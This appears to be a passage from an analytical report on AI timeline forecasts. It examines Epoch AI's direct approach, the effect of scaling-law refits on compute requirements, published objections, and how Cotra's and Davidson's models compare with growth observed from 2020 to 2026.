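The direct approach doesn't use the brain in its calculation, so it offers a rough independent check on the anchors. A dense language model with 3e14 parameters and 21.2 tokens per parameter would take about 1.1e31 FLOP to train. By the direct approach's formula, a judge at the median slowdown would need between 5,000 and 12,000 tokens of the model's writing to identify it, depending on which constants the forecaster uses. That is the length of one or two scientific papers, so a brain-sized language model is near the lower end of what Barnett and Besiroglu would accept as transformative. The agreement is loose, since a judge five times as efficient would identify the same model within half a paper.

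Because the direct approach holds loss fixed, a better scaling law lowers its compute requirement. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tested this in *Now this is forecasting* by running Epoch AI's notebook with the original constants and then the refitted ones. The median requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The table shows a similar fall. The refitted constants make loss fall only slightly faster with compute, but over ten orders of magnitude of extrapolation, that difference lowers the requirement by a factor of 100 or more.

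The other inputs matter at least as much. When Convergence Analysis raised the required length of text tenfold in the interactive tool, the median date moved from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives one reason why such changes add so much time. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but they don't change how steeply compute rises with quality. At Forethought's figure of 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the 6.5 orders of magnitude needed for a tenfold longer text would take six years. Epoch AI's tool produces a longer delay partly because it caps spending and algorithmic gains.

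The method gives an upper bound, but a forecast needs a best guess, so Epoch AI also moved every value towards 1e25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It kept five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude (OOM), a fraction chosen by judgement, so a requirement of 6e34 FLOP becomes about 1e32. This lowers the estimate by nearly 3 OOM, more than the compute-optimal law adds to any of the anchors. With these inputs the tool's median date was 2029, although Convergence Analysis reported 2033 from the version it used.

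### Objections to the direct approach

Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He published it because he thought the alternatives, including the biological anchors, were probably worse. Its main advantage, in his view, was that researchers could test it. They could show volunteers text one word at a time, ask them to stop at 90% confidence, and compare their speed with that of an ideal judge. This would measure the slowdown more directly than anyone can measure the brain's computing power or the effective horizon.

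One commenter objected that the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is the loss that one kind of network, trained in one way on one collection of text, would reach with unlimited compute, and has nothing to do with the unpredictability of human text. Barnett replied that the two should coincide if the network can represent a wide enough range of patterns, but conceded that real networks probably cannot, partly because they process a limited amount of text at a time. This concession is more damaging than he allowed, because at the median inputs the model has to come within about 0.0045 nats of the true floor. If the network's own floor is 0.03 nats above the true one, an ideal judge would never need more than about 60 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's, and a person at the median slowdown would never need more than about 3,100, however much compute the developer used. Published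 fits of the formula's floor, E, differ by more than 0.03 nats.

Other commenters doubted that a law fitted to web pages applies to science. Developers have probably already trained on most of the available scientific papers, so adding other text could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at research. New discoveries are also, by definition, unlike the papers already written, and much of science is observation of the world, which text records only in part. Barnett largely agreed. He was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and accepted that large economic effects might not follow at once.

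Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, focused on the mathematics. He noted that the scaling law has four adjustable constants besides the floor, enough to fit many shapes, though he thought most of the uncertainty was about whether the law would keep holding. He disliked the constant slowdown because a judge who knew about it could update faster. He added that people probably also update in the wrong direction on some evidence. The method also assumes that judges stop when their confidence is just over the required level, which would be false for a model that wrote almost perfectly but occasionally made an obvious mistake. Sempere still liked the approach and recommended publication. He described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thought the report should have said so more prominently.

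Data is a further obstacle. At the median inputs, the optimal run needs about 2e16 tokens with the refitted constants and 2e18 with the original ones. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of public text at 3e14 tokens. A developer could make up some of the difference with a larger model, but the run would no longer be compute-optimal and would need more FLOP than the table gives.

Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI the direct approach uses, defended rough estimates of this kind in November 2021, more than a year before the direct approach appeared. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but valued it for limiting the range of plausible dates. His reasoning applies only partly to the direct approach, which gives just an upper bound on compute and so can rule out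 very late dates but not early ones.

### Forecasts that kept the older requirement

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra accepted that a brain-sized model needs more data than she had thought, but she did not publish recomputed neural network anchors. Finnveden's rerun is therefore the closest thing to an official revision, and he presented it as a quick calculation in a comment.

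Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over most human work, changed a different part of the forecast. It added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* attributes the move in the median from 2053 to 2043 to that loop. The article also reports Davidson's estimate that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, also includes such a loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast that reviews earlier ones, says that both models estimate the compute needed to automate everything with the same method as the biological anchors report.

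The scaling law affects Davidson's model only through the training requirement, which users can change. A commenter on Barnett's proposal entered 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP and got dates of roughly 2029 and 2044, or about three years per order of magnitude (OOM). The commenter then doubled the assumed return on software research, which they thought fit the evidence better, and got 2027 and 2033, a little over one year per OOM. A rise of 1.8 OOM, the best estimate of how much the new law raises Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, would delay the forecast by about five years on the first setting and two on the second.

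The earlier *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses the brain as a reference point without fixing the model's size to it. It starts from a network that performs one second of the brain's computation each time it processes an input, which takes between 1e12 and 1e16 parameters. It assumes that the brain has learned everything a network of that size can learn, then uses the Kaplan laws to find that an efficiently trained model would need to be only 2 to 2.25 times larger to reach the same loss. According to a note added in 2022, the analysis leaves out models like Chinchilla. The omission matters less because the estimate allows data exponents from 0.5 to 1, which includes the compute-optimal value of 1.

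### What the retrospectives examined

By 2026 forecasters had about five years of data to check the predictions against. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025, and Astral Codex Ten used the comparison in February 2026 to explain why Cotra's dates were too late. In that comparison, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending on computation and its price, but they did not account for training runs getting longer and greatly underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress.

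*Takeoff speeds update*, probably Crox's own account of the work, reports effective compute growth of about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Astral Codex Ten's figures are 10.7 and 3.6. The two comparisons may use different versions of the model or of Epoch AI's data, but in both the original model greatly underestimated growth. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

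The comparison covers only how fast effective compute grows, not how much compute a transformative model needs. Astral Codex Ten does not check the data exponent either. It argues that the choice of anchor matters little, because the model has to cross about 12 OOM from GPT-3, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. Leaving out the compute requirement is understandable, because growth rates can be observed each year, while nobody can observe the requirement until somebody trains a transformative model.

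The scaling law's share of the error can be estimated, but it depends on how the forecaster uses the law. Within Cotra's method, the new law makes the forecast later. Her dates were already too late, so the old data rule offset part of the error rather than causing any of it. Crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting the growth rate removes about ten years from the forecast, while correcting the data rule adds 1 to 4.5 years.

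If a forecaster counts the better split of compute between parameters and training data as algorithmic progress, it explains a small part of Cotra's shortfall. That shortfall was 0.36 OOM a year, or about 1.8 OOM over five years. The better split would have saved 0.2 to 0.3 OOM on GPT-3 or Gopher, between an eighth and a sixth of the shortfall, and the share would be larger for bigger models.

Cotra gave the data exponent a wide distribution but treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single fixed value. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her for fixing that rate, which excluded the threefold yearly gains that Epoch AI later measured.
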